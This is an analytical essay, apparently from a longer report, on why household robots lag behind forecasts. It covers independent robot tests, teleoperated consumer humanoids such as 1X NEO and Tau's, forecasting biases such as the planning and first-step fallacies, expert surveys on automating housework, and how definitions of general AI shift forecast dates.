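The largest test by people who don't make home robots gave much lower scores. For *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), hired operators tried eight AI systems between 17 September and 28 October at 124 sites, including homes, offices, dormitories, food courts and factories. At each site, an operator made up a task using whatever objects were there, and two systems attempted it one after the other on the same robot. The operator did not know which system was which. The research team is mostly academic, though one member also seems to be an author of MolmoAct2, one of the models tested.

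In 5,699 such comparisons, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six kinds of task, which included picking things up, opening and closing things, and handling cloth. The operators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. Success averaged 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

These rates are not directly comparable with the companies' own. Figure chose three jobs in advance and trained for them, while the RoboColosseum operators could ask for anything that seemed feasible. RoboColosseum's robots were mostly arms mounted on trolleys or tables, and one was a cheap hobby model. The test used Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which was well over a year old, and did not include Figure's model. But households also make up their own tasks, so this outside test is closer to what a buyer would want to know.

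A second part of the study measured how quickly the models learn. For each of 20 tasks, people gave 100 demonstrations by remotely controlling a robot at the test location, and five of the models trained on them. π0.5 then succeeded in 94% of attempts with a two-armed robot, 84% with a standard laboratory arm and 78% with the hobby arm. It swept up with a dustpan and brush in all 25 attempts.

A robot can learn a single chore quite well if someone first demonstrates the chore 100 times in the same room. Even at a minute per demonstration, teaching each chore takes 100 minutes of teleoperation, and probably more if someone moves the furniture.

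The same training did not work on a walking humanoid, the Unitree G1. None of the models finished any of the robot's five tasks, and the best completed less than a quarter of the steps on average. Operators also stopped two tests with the two-armed robot for safety, one after a single attempt. Figure, 1X and Tau Robotics run their own software on their humanoids, so their robots may do better than the G1, but no comparable outside test of them exists.

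General-purpose AI models did surprisingly well in the study, though none was good enough to work unsupervised in a kitchen. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 controlled robots without the demonstrations used to train the specialised models. In 901 comparisons with those models, they got further with the task in 394, less far in 265 and equally far in 242. On average, Opus and Astra did clearly better than the specialised models, while Grok did worse.

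### A different request in the same room

Some models that do well in standard tests mostly ignore their instructions. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) changed only the instructions in simulated scenes where the model π0.5 had succeeded 93.8% of the time. Its success rate fell to 21.4% across 59 new tasks. When the new instruction named a different destination, such as the stove instead of the plate, it failed in all 260 attempts.

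The standard test used one instruction for each arrangement of objects, so a model could do well by learning which movement went with which picture. Hou and Zhao tried to correct this with more training. After training on one new instruction, the model succeeded 90% of the time. After training on five new instructions and an old one, it succeeded 28% of the time, and less often when they mixed in many more of the old tasks.

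Physical Intelligence has worked on the same weakness. In its recordings of clearing tables, people always put the dishes in one bin and the rubbish in another. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, π0.7 followed the instruction far more often than π0.5, though the company again ran the test itself.

Even a model that responds to the wording of instructions may fail to handle the way people normally talk. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 50 people videos of simple tasks and asked how they would tell another person to do them. For tasks with one action, people used about nine words and stated nearly everything. For tasks with three or more actions, they used about 16 words and spelled out only a fifth of the actions. For example, they would say "put all the yellow objects in the left bin" without listing the objects.

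Xu and Wu tested π0.5 on 120 simulated tasks. It succeeded 38% of the time when the command named every action, object and destination, but 22.8% of the time when the command stated only what the speaker wanted, such as having the objects sorted by colour.

A chatbot could turn a vague request into exact steps, but that would solve only part of the problem, since 38% is still a poor score. The robot succeeded more often when it got its instructions one at a time. Returning the arm to its starting position between steps raised the success rate by another 12 percentage points, which suggests that the model had trouble continuing from positions that were rare in its training data.

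Small physical changes can matter too. *FoldBack* (2026) describes a robot that folded a pair of trousers in 80% of attempts when they lay as they had in training, and in 60% when they were turned by 20 to 30 degrees. Each figure comes from 15 attempts, so the difference is 12 successes against nine and could be due to chance. The robot's performance on garments it had never handled was better measured, with 60 attempts. It folded two-thirds of them, while two rival methods managed about a third or less.

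### Robots for sale and for hire

1X began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid that weighs 30 kilograms, on 28 October 2025. 1X (2026) says it sold its entire first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. The current order page lists a refundable deposit of $200, according to Market Business News. If every early buyer paid that amount, they put down about $2 million for robots priced at $200 million in total, so the orders are weak evidence of how many people will pay in full.

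1X started full production in California in April 2026 and used the first robots off the line in its own laboratory and home tests. It planned to start delivering to American customers before the end of the year. By November, it had not published a count of deliveries.

1X promises only that its NEO robot can do basic chores without help. For other chores, according to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the owner books a session with a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and steers it with a virtual-reality headset. Lights on the robot's head change colour while someone is connected. The robot won't clean rooms that the owner marks as off limits, and cooking is blocked at first. 1X uses these sessions to train NEO, which Bernt Børnich, who runs the company, describes as a kind of social contract with the first buyers.

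In one of the first tests by a reporter, a person steered NEO the whole time. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, which was no faster than SpeedFolding in 2022. It also nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. Dr. Web's *1X NEO Humanoid* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal test, apparently the same one, as evidence that NEO can load a dishwasher, but doesn't mention the operator. 1X itself is open about using operators, unlike the exhibitors of the Miracle Kitchen.

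Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's fingers can now sense touch and control their force, abilities Brooks says most robot hands lack. Vargas says the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

Since the summer of 2026, Tau Robotics has let some San Francisco residents hire one of its humanoid robots for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* lists vacuuming, wiping kitchen counters and taking out the rubbish among the chores. Technicians watch through the robot's cameras and take over when it gets stuck. Alexander Koch, who runs the company, told CBS News that the robot can't climb stairs and that where it vacuums is "directed by mostly humans at the moment". Each robot costs $50,000 to make, so it would have to work almost 1,700 paid hours to cover that, not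 counting the technicians' wages.

The Chinese firm UniX AI makes the most ambitious claims. Live Science's *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* says the firm has announced commercial deliveries of Panther, a wheeled humanoid that can make a bed, clean a toilet and fry an egg. There are no known independent tests of Panther or of SeeLight S1, a home robot from the Chinese company GigaAI.

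| Robot | Price | Work it does | Human help | Number in homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | Basic chores | Remote operator, by appointment | Not published; over 10,000 ordered, by 1X's count |
| Tau Robotics' humanoid | $30 an hour | Vacuuming, counters, rubbish | Constant remote supervision | Pilot open to 1,000 households |
| UniX AI Panther | No confirmed price | Beds, toilets and breakfast, by the firm's account | Not known | Deliveries announced, number not known |
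| Figure 03 | $89,000, businesses only | Beds, towels and toys in tests | None in the tests, by Figure's account | Not on sale for homes |

Neither 1X nor Tau has published what share of its robots' working time is spent under human control. That is the most useful single number for judging a home robot, because one that needs help for one minute an hour is a very different product from one that needs it for 40 minutes.

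One home robot that helps a family every day does almost nothing that requires handling objects. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is testing with Brenda and Brian Marquis. It rolls into the living room several times a day to play exercise videos for Brian, who has dementia, and to remind him to eat and drink, but it doesn't cook his lunch.

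### What makers and experts expect

1X plans to be able to build more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. Tau wants to do 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027 and expand to other countries by 2028. Koch expects the robots to need no technicians from about 2028 or 2029. Figure hopes to rent out home robots for about $600 a month and eventually sell them for less than $20,000, but has set no date.

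Investors are also optimistic. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that the company was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion in October, though it concedes that real-world uses of robots "are not easy". Morgan Stanley has forecast nearly a billion humanoids worldwide by 2050 if prices fall a lot and people accept the robots.

The experts cited by CBS News think humanoids will need at least five or ten years to do household tasks effectively and reliably, which means 2031 at the earliest. Zornitsa Todorova of Barclays also says meaningful adoption is at least five years away, although the bank expects the market to grow to $200 billion by 2035. Barclays estimates that companies deployed about 15,000 humanoids in 2025, nine-tenths of them in industry, which leaves about 1,500 for every other use. Goldberg says home cleaning is another decade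 away and "we're not close to having humanoid butlers". Brooks gave a similar date a year earlier.

Most of these forecasts are compatible. 1X's target is about how many robots it can build, while the experts' forecasts are about what robots can do reliably. Both could be right if tens of thousands of households buy a robot that needs frequent help, just as people bought the Trilobite before it could clean a whole floor. Only Tau's forecast conflicts with the experts'. If its technicians are gone by 2029 and the robots still clean kitchens properly, the experts will have been too cautious by at least two years.

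## Why do forecasters misjudge ordinary tasks?

The experts who doubt Tau's timetable can cite many household robots that arrived late or never arrived. Psychologists, philosophers and roboticists have suggested several reasons why people promise such machines too soon. Most of these reasons would make people too optimistic about any new technology, but in the surveys, AI researchers were too pessimistic about some mathematics and language tasks, which machines managed years earlier than they expected. An explanation of the Jetsons fallacy should account for both errors, or at least for why people are too optimistic about tasks like laundry but not about tasks like algebra.

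### Judging a task by its effort

Because clearing a table takes a person little effort, it seems easy to automate. Mitchell finds this assumption in remarks by leading AI researchers. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, roughly the time a person needs to recognise their mother, which dismisses much of what the eyes and hands do. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, said that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it "either now or in the near future". Mitchell thinks Ng vastly underestimated unconscious perception. Ng's rule has done quite well for recognising faces and speech, but it covers only mental tasks. Applying it to a physical task such as picking up a wet glass, which also takes a person about a second, leads to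 forecasts that are far too early.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested how people predict ChatGPT's performance, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics study. ChatGPT answered 82% of them correctly and people answered 67%. How hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would get it right. Participants earned money for accurate predictions, yet they gave ChatGPT a lower chance of solving the problems that people find hard. Their predictions fell about half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for a randomly chosen person, so they allowed for some difference between the two, but far too little.

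A likely reason is that people reason from what they know, and they know far more about themselves than about an unfamiliar machine. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) takes this explanation from psychological research on why people attribute human traits to objects. The mathematics experiment is limited evidence about robots because its participants were members of the public predicting what an existing program would do, not roboticists predicting what a machine would do in 2035.

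### Inferring competence from one performance

One of the seven common errors Brooks lists in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) is to see a machine perform a task and assume it has the wider competence of a person who can do the same thing. If a person tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby could play. In 2017, a program could produce the same caption but could not answer those questions. About six years later, chatbots that accept pictures could answer them, so anyone misled by the captions would have been several years early, a smaller mistake than Brooks's example suggests.

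People can easily make the same mistake with home robots, because a person who makes a bed well can surely also pick up the toys around it. Figure's humanoid made the bed in two out of three attempts but finished tidying up in only two out of five.

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants decide 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI. After each decision, participants learned whether their choice had solved the problem. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. But when the AI had a name and a human style, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. Those who always chose the AI had probably concluded that because it was better at hard problems,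 it must also be better at easy ones. Someone who sees a computer win at chess and expects it to manage the laundry makes the same inference.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. But people generalise only so far. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements in which people saw a language model's answer to one question and said whether it changed their expectations about another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer did not change their expectations. A person might infer from an answer about college physics that the model can do elementary mathematics, but infer nothing about Japanese literature. Seeing an AI win at chess may therefore lead few people to expect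 that a robot can fold shirts, but a video of a robot folding a towel could easily lead them to expect it.

Brooks also says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. They imagine future machines as magic, with no limits. They assume that a word such as "learning" means the same for a machine as for a person, and that exponential growth will continue. They also picture one new machine in an otherwise unchanged world, which is the Jetsons fallacy in Rigney's sense. In the film *Bicentennial Man*, for example, a robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) considers four of the seven errors on Brooks's list particularly relevant to the current excitement about AI.

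The last error Brooks lists is expecting hardware to spread as quickly as software. A web company can release new code every hour at almost no cost, and its engineers get used to that pace. Physical equipment is expensive to replace, so owners keep it for decades. Most factories still run on a kind of controller that dates from 1968, and in 2017 Tesla was advertising for technicians to program it. Unlike most of the others, this error should affect forecasts about robots much more than those about chatbots.

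### The first-step fallacy

A robot that vacuums the floor can seem partway to one that tidies it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this reasoning the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It treats an early success as the start of a continuous path to the goal, so that any improvement counts as progress. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) objects that climbing a hill doesn't assure anyone of reaching the sky. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

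Makers have spent 25 years improving the robot vacuum cleaner's navigation, for example, without bringing it any closer to picking up a sock.

Other first steps did lead to working products. Waymo's taxis developed from the cars in DARPA's desert races. In 2021 Mitchell cited the description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence" as an example of the fallacy. That description is still disputed, but GPT-3 was clearly a step towards ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the following year. Dreyfus went much further than warning against overconfidence. In 2012, just as neural networks were transforming image recognition, he wrote that there was no reason to think researchers were making any progress towards AI.

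An early success is weak but real evidence that a design will lead to a product. Suppose engineers try ten designs, two of which would eventually lead to a product. Both of those produce an impressive demonstration, but so do four of the eight that fail. Seeing a demonstration then raises the chance that a design will succeed from 20% to 33%. A forecaster who treats success as certain after a demonstration is badly overconfident, but one who ignores the demonstration is also wrong.

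### The planning fallacy

Forecasters who have found the right path to automating a task can still misjudge how long it will take. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's confidence that their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects have run late. They argued that people usually take an inside view, working out the steps of the project and imagining how they will complete them. An outside view would instead be based on how long similar projects took. The inside view leaves out delays that nobody plans, such as an illness or a broken computer.

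Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in their final semester when they would submit their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. These averages leave out four students who had not finished two semesters later, so the full delay was longer. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they had predicted. They also predicted how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and only about half the students met them. Still, students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

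In a later experiment about a computer assignment, reminding students of their past assignments did not make them less optimistic. The bias disappeared only when they also had to connect those experiences to the new assignment. Their predictions were still no more accurate on average, because some were too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

These students were predicting their own work, whereas most people who forecast home robots are not building one. Buehler and colleagues also gave other students information about someone doing the computer assignment, including that person's own prediction, and asked when the person would finish. The people doing the assignment predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days, which was too pessimistic.

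The planning fallacy should therefore apply best to people forecasting their own projects, such as Fredkin with his household robot or Elon Musk with his robotaxis. It doesn't explain the 2016 survey's laundry forecast well. Most of the AI researchers who made that forecast were observers of robotics, so if they were like the students, they should have been too pessimistic. Todd's comparison of software forecasts fits the experiment better, since company leaders were slightly too hopeful and the public was not hopeful enough. But company leaders also have money at stake, which could also have made them too hopeful.

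Students writing a thesis also know that others have finished one and roughly what steps it takes. Nobody has built a general home robot, so even a careful list of steps may omit a problem that takes ten years to solve. The lack of a precedent makes the inside view less reliable, but it also makes the outside view hard to apply. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the usual method of collecting similar past projects, seeing how they turned out and comparing the new project with them. The robot vacuum took about five years to go from a public demonstration to the shops, while the driverless car took 33 years to go from Dickmanns's motorway drive to a public taxi service. If we count from 2025, when Physical Intelligence's robot cleaned kitchens in unfamiliar homes, the vacuum's timeline suggests a product in 2030 and the car's timeline one in 2058.

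### Always the same number of years away

In 1960 Simon said that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. The next year Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robot of science fiction within 10 or 15. More than six decades later, Goldberg puts automated home cleaning about a decade away. These forecasts come from different people and concern different machines, so they don't prove a pattern, but many forecasts seem to put the goal about the same number of years away no matter when they are made.

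It can be reasonable to forecast, year after year, that a technology is the same number of years away. Suppose the technology needs a discovery that has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to one half at about 13.5 years. Until the discovery arrives, a well-informed forecaster should therefore always give a median of 13.5 more years. If forecasters do this every year and the discovery takes 40 years, 27 of their 40 forecasts will be too early and 13 too late.

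The argument is weaker for a technology that improves through steady engineering, because each solved problem should bring completion closer. Dates for such projects often slip anyway. SpaceX announced its Falcon Heavy rocket in 2011 and expected to fly it in 2013, but it first flew in February 2018, about five years late. Brooks cites this delay to argue that things always take longer than people think. By contrast, scientists have worked on practical fusion power since the 1950s, and Brooks doubts that many people would believe any date for it.

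Many forecasts that place a technology a fixed number of years away may come from habit more than calculation. Ten years is a round number, long enough for unknown problems to be solved and soon enough to be interesting. It is also long enough for most people to forget who made the forecast.

### Promises that pay

Forecasters often have reasons to name an early date even if they don't believe it. A company that sells robots wants customers and investors now, and an early date may help attract them. Buehler and colleagues note that people who propose large public projects may deliberately underestimate costs and delays to win approval. The Sydney Opera House was expected to open in 1963 and cost $7 million. It opened in 1973, on a smaller scale, and cost $102 million.

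The need to raise money can also encourage researchers to make optimistic forecasts. Brooks admits that when he was raising funds for more than 90 research groups at a large MIT laboratory he ran, he showed sponsors how quickly the iPod's memory was growing. The memory available for $400 or less rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year had 256. Once a music player could hold all of a person's music, photographs and videos, few customers would pay for more.

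Optimistic forecasts can attract funding, and the researchers who made the boldest promises may have spent the money by the time funders cut back. Mitchell describes cycles in which apparent breakthroughs lead to confident predictions and large investments, followed by disappointment and cuts. The British government's critical Lighthill report of 1973 contributed to one such collapse. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that investors might abandon the whole field if driverless vehicles failed, and funding dried up about five years later.

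Magazines have a simpler motive for predicting change, since few readers would buy one to learn that housework will be much the same in ten years. Brooks criticizes a MarketWatch article that seemed to predict that robots would replace 95% of a million American grounds and maintenance workers within 10 to 20 years. He found no robots doing those jobs and no realistic demonstrations of robots doing them.

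Incentives are a good explanation for mistaken forecasts in advertisements, exhibitions and company targets. They are a less convincing explanation for those in surveys, where a researcher's answer is averaged with the others and brings in no money.

### Sixty-five experts on housework

The most detailed survey about ordinary tasks shows how much a forecast can depend on who makes it. In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan about 17 kinds of housework and care. They sought experts from universities, corporate laboratories, start-ups, venture capital and marketing, and similar numbers of women and men.

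The study ran from September 2020 to June 2021 and used the Delphi method, like the RAND study of 1964. Each of the 65 experts estimated how much of the time people spend on each task could be automated within five and ten years. After seeing the group's answers, 57 revised at least some of their own. The typical spread of the ten-year estimates shrank from 28 percentage points to 24, so the experts moved somewhat closer but still disagreed.

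On average, the experts thought that 27% of the time spent on a task could be automated within five years and 39% within ten. The ten-year figure was 44% for housework and 28% for care. It was highest for grocery shopping (59%) and lowest for physical childcare (21%). Dish washing was at 47%, cooking and cleaning at 46%, and ironing and folding at 44%. The housework average includes three shopping and service tasks, much of which people can do on a screen. These average 54%, while the nine tasks that involve handling things around the home average 40%. The experts apparently did not expect physical chores to be the easiest to automate.

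The experts' ten-year automation forecasts, averaged over all tasks, ranged from 9% for the most pessimistic expert to 72% for the most optimistic. Country and sex accounted for part of the difference.

| Experts | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| British men | 34% | 46% |
| British women | 28% | 38% |
| Japanese women | 26% | 38% |
| Japanese men | 22% | 35% |

British experts' ten-year estimates averaged 42%, about 17% higher than the Japanese experts' 36%. In the study's discussion, Lehdonvirta and colleagues give this difference as 33%, which fits the five-year estimates instead. They also stress the pessimism of the Japanese men, but the British men look more unusual in the ten-year figures, since the other three groups are within three points of each other.

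Japanese men were the least optimistic of the four groups about automating housework, although working-age men in Japan do only 18% as much domestic work as women, compared with 56% in the UK. This counts against the popular idea that forecasters underestimate how hard chores are to automate because they never do them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that the Japanese men saw little demand for machines that do housework because their wives did most of it. The evidence is thin, however, because the four groups averaged only about 16 people each and were not a random sample.

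Experts in corporate laboratories and start-ups gave lower ten-year estimates (35%) than academics (40%) or people in business (42%). This is evidence against both the planning fallacy and incentives as explanations, since either should make the people closest to building the machines the most hopeful. But these experts were estimating what the whole field would achieve, and many had probably never worked on a home robot.

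A panel's average therefore depends on its members, and a panel of British men would have reported a figure ten points higher than one of Japanese men. The experts also disagreed about what they were forecasting. Although they were asked to consider only technical feasibility, most of their explanations for the low care estimates cited other obstacles, such as whether parents would accept a machine looking after a child. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that such forecasts are always partly about society. They add that forecasts can change what happens, because investors and governments act on them.

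The deadline for the five-year estimates has now passed. The experts thought 31% of ironing and folding time and 33% of dish-washing time could be automated by then. Both figures look too high, given how much help home robots still need, though the question defined automation so broadly that we can't be sure. Their estimate of 27% for teaching a child looks much more reasonable now that chatbots can explain homework.

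### The opposite error

General optimism can't explain why researchers' 2016 forecasts for the Putnam competition were decades too late. The first-step fallacy (treating every early success as a step on a sure path) and the planning fallacy (not allowing for delays) would have led them to expect mathematical programs too soon. Simon made that mistake in 1957, when he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40. These fallacies may help explain why early forecasts of every kind were too hopeful, but not why later ones were too early about laundry and too late about mathematics.

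The idea that forecasters judge tasks by human effort fits that contrast much better. Folding a shirt is easy for people, so forecasters expect machines to manage it sooner than they do. They expect Putnam problems to take machines too long because people find them hard. *Angry Birds*, a game that children play, also arrived later than forecast. Conversation is the main exception. It takes people little effort, yet ChatGPT met several language milestones years before the dates in the 2022 survey. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, together with walking down a crowded pavement. Experts who have learned that things people find easy are hard for machines may overcorrect.

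Brooks describes people who see a machine succeed and overestimate its competence, but people can also see it fail at something easy and underestimate it. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 905 current or expectant parents, who read useless answers from a parenting-advice chatbot. Some saw mistakes that a person might make, and others saw equally useless answers that no sensible person would give. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second, although most of the chatbot's answers were good. Similarly, someone who saw ChatGPT miscount the letters in "strawberry" might have concluded that it would never be good at mathematics. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also treats overestimating and underestimating AI as separate errors, and cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided a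 forecasting program after watching it make forecasts, even when it had beaten a human forecaster.

Fixed-distance forecasting can produce both errors, as the surveys illustrated, but it doesn't explain why laundry was slow to automate. Brooks's point about hardware and software explains a difference between robots and chatbots, but it applies only to forecasts of sales and use. It can't explain a wrong date in a survey that asked when a laboratory could build the machine.

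Bad luck may explain much of the remaining error. A reasonable forecaster in 2016 might have expected language, mathematics and manipulation all to improve at the same moderate rate. Language models then improved far faster than most researchers expected, while robotic manipulation did not. This forecaster would have predicted automation too late for mathematics and too early for laundry without misjudging the difficulty of either. Brooks argued in 2017 that the success of deep learning was an isolated event and that no law determines how often such events occur. Researchers would need to know forecasters' reasons to separate bias from bad luck, but most surveys record only the predicted dates.

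## What does the lag in physical work imply for forecasts of general AI?

Slow progress on robots that can do tasks like laundry delays general AI only under definitions that include physical work. Among forecasts made between 2024 and 2026, those that require robots don't consistently give later dates than those that don't, because their definitions also differ in how much else a machine must be able to do.

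### Definitions with and without robots

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) excludes physical work from its definition of general AI, so a system could qualify without being able to load a dishwasher. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

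In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore only 40% (80% times 50%). If it happens before 2100, they gave a 75% chance that it happens by 2065, so their overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. That date is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

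Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from volunteers, includes a little physical work in its question about the "first general AI system". According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a single system must get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, do well on exam questions from many subjects, and control a robot that assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions. The median forecast moved from September 2032 in March 2026 to November 2030 in autumn, when half of the probability lay between March 2028 and October 2036.

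The definition that requires a robot therefore has a forecast date about 20 years earlier than the one that doesn't. One reason is that Metaculus accepts a single demonstration of the assembly, whereas the institute's definition covers every desk job and limits the cost. The forecasters are also different people, and some on Metaculus may be predicting general AI as they imagine it instead of checking the listed conditions.

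AI Impacts, whose surveys supplied the forecasts for laundry and Lego, includes all physical work in its questions about general AI. It asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks others the same question about every occupation. Portfolio reports the medians from December 2024, the latest available.

| Forecasters | What the machine must do | Physical work | Median |
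|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Beat top professionals in every non-physical occupation | None | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Its superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | None | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, autumn 2026 | Pass a short list of tests | One demonstration | November 2030 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | All | 2042 |
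| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | All | 2098 |

Anyone who quotes a date for general AI without defining it can therefore pick from a range of nearly 70 years. The AI researchers' date for machines doing every task, including plumbing, is earlier than the institute's date for desk work alone. The two forecasts can't both be good, since a machine that can do every task can do desk work too. Cost doesn't resolve the conflict, because the AI researchers' definition requires machines to do the work more cheaply than people.

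### Why "all tasks" comes decades before "all occupations"

In the 2023 survey, the medians were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Both questions include physical work, so the 69-year gap doesn't measure how long robots will need to catch up with software. Someone who thinks that no machine will replace plumbers before 2100 should give a date after 2100 to both questions, because mending a pipe is a task as well as part of an occupation.

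Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising because the two questions describe almost the same event. An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself a complex task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet the forecast date for occupations was more than 60 years later than the date for tasks in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 56 years later in 2024. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. If respondents took both questions to mean the same event, the difference must be a framing effect, where a question's wording or setting changes the answer.

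The question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but the question about all occupations did not. Respondents answered the question about all occupations after giving dates for four jobs and naming one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. As *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* explains, different participants answered the two questions, so nobody had to notice or defend the inconsistency.

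The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests another explanation in *AI Impacts Survey*. Respondents may have expected people to bar machines from at least one job, or somebody somewhere to go on working. The question told them to consider only feasibility, but Lehdonvirta's panel on housework often ignored a similar instruction.

Physical work could still contribute to the gap because of how the questions were worded. "Every task" may make respondents think of the tests that AI researchers run on computers, while "every occupation" may make them think of builders and nurses. But the occupations they named as the last to be automated were most often in computing, mathematics and science.

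The gap between tasks and occupations appears whether researchers named years or gave probabilities. Adamczewski reports that in 2023, among those who named years, the median time to a 50% chance of automation was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was 50% within 40 years for tasks and 10% within 50 years for occupations. He treats the two questions as two attempts to measure the same thing and pools the answers. The pooled median is 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

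Pooling is better than quoting whichever date suits an argument, and Adamczewski finds that people have quoted the earlier date far more often. But the pooled median doesn't show how deeply researchers disagree. He found that many put the chance of full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100 near zero, while many others put it near certainty.

### From slow robots to slow AI

People who cite the missing robot maid as a reason to expect general AI late usually have something like this argument in mind:

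1. A general AI could do ordinary tasks at least as well as most adults.
2. Machines can't yet do ordinary tasks reliably in unfamiliar homes.
3. They will not be able to for several decades.
4. So general AI is several decades away.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and outside tests of home robots support the second premise. The first premise is true under AI Impacts' definitions but false under the Forecasting Research Institute's. Metaculus requires only a demonstration, not reliable performance.

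The third premise is the weakest, because the experts' estimates for home robots start at five or ten years, not several decades. If the robots take about ten years, the argument rules out a general AI that does housework in 2028 but not one in 2036.

Even if general AI means desk work only, the robots' lag may matter to forecasts. Housework is hard to automate because the goals are vague, every room is different, unusual problems come up often though each one is rare, and no program can check whether the job is done. Much office work has the same difficulties, so it may also be slow to automate even though it involves no physical work.

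We can't judge whether this is right from the lag in robots alone. Suppose someone gives even odds to two explanations, one that the lag comes from problems with hands, touch and missing recordings, and the other that it comes from messiness of every kind. If laundry robots were 90% likely to be late under either explanation, their being late doesn't change the odds. To separate the explanations, we need to look at messy work that involves no physical handling.

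### Messy work without robots

Two tests of such work, published within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, had very different results. For *GDPval*, OpenAI collected tasks, such as drafting a legal brief, from professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals compared a human expert's work with an AI model's without knowing which was which, and judged the best model's work at least as good in just under half of the cases. In December, OpenAI reported 71% for its new model, GPT-5.2.

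The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI ran the other test, the *Remote Labor Index*. They gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard that a reasonable client would have accepted.

All of this was work on a computer, so robotics can't explain the difference. OpenAI's tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and most required one or a few documents. The freelance projects were longer and required many kinds of files that had to fit together. This supports the view that messiness slows automation in general. However, many of the projects required the agent to judge how a drawing or a film looked, so weak vision may have caused some of the failures. The 2.5% figure is also more than a year old, which is a long time at the current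 rate of progress.

Programming shows a similar contrast. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI tools, although models were already doing well on self-contained programming problems. The developers knew their code well and had standards that automatic tests didn't check. In February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but it could no longer measure the effect well because many developers didn't want to work without AI.

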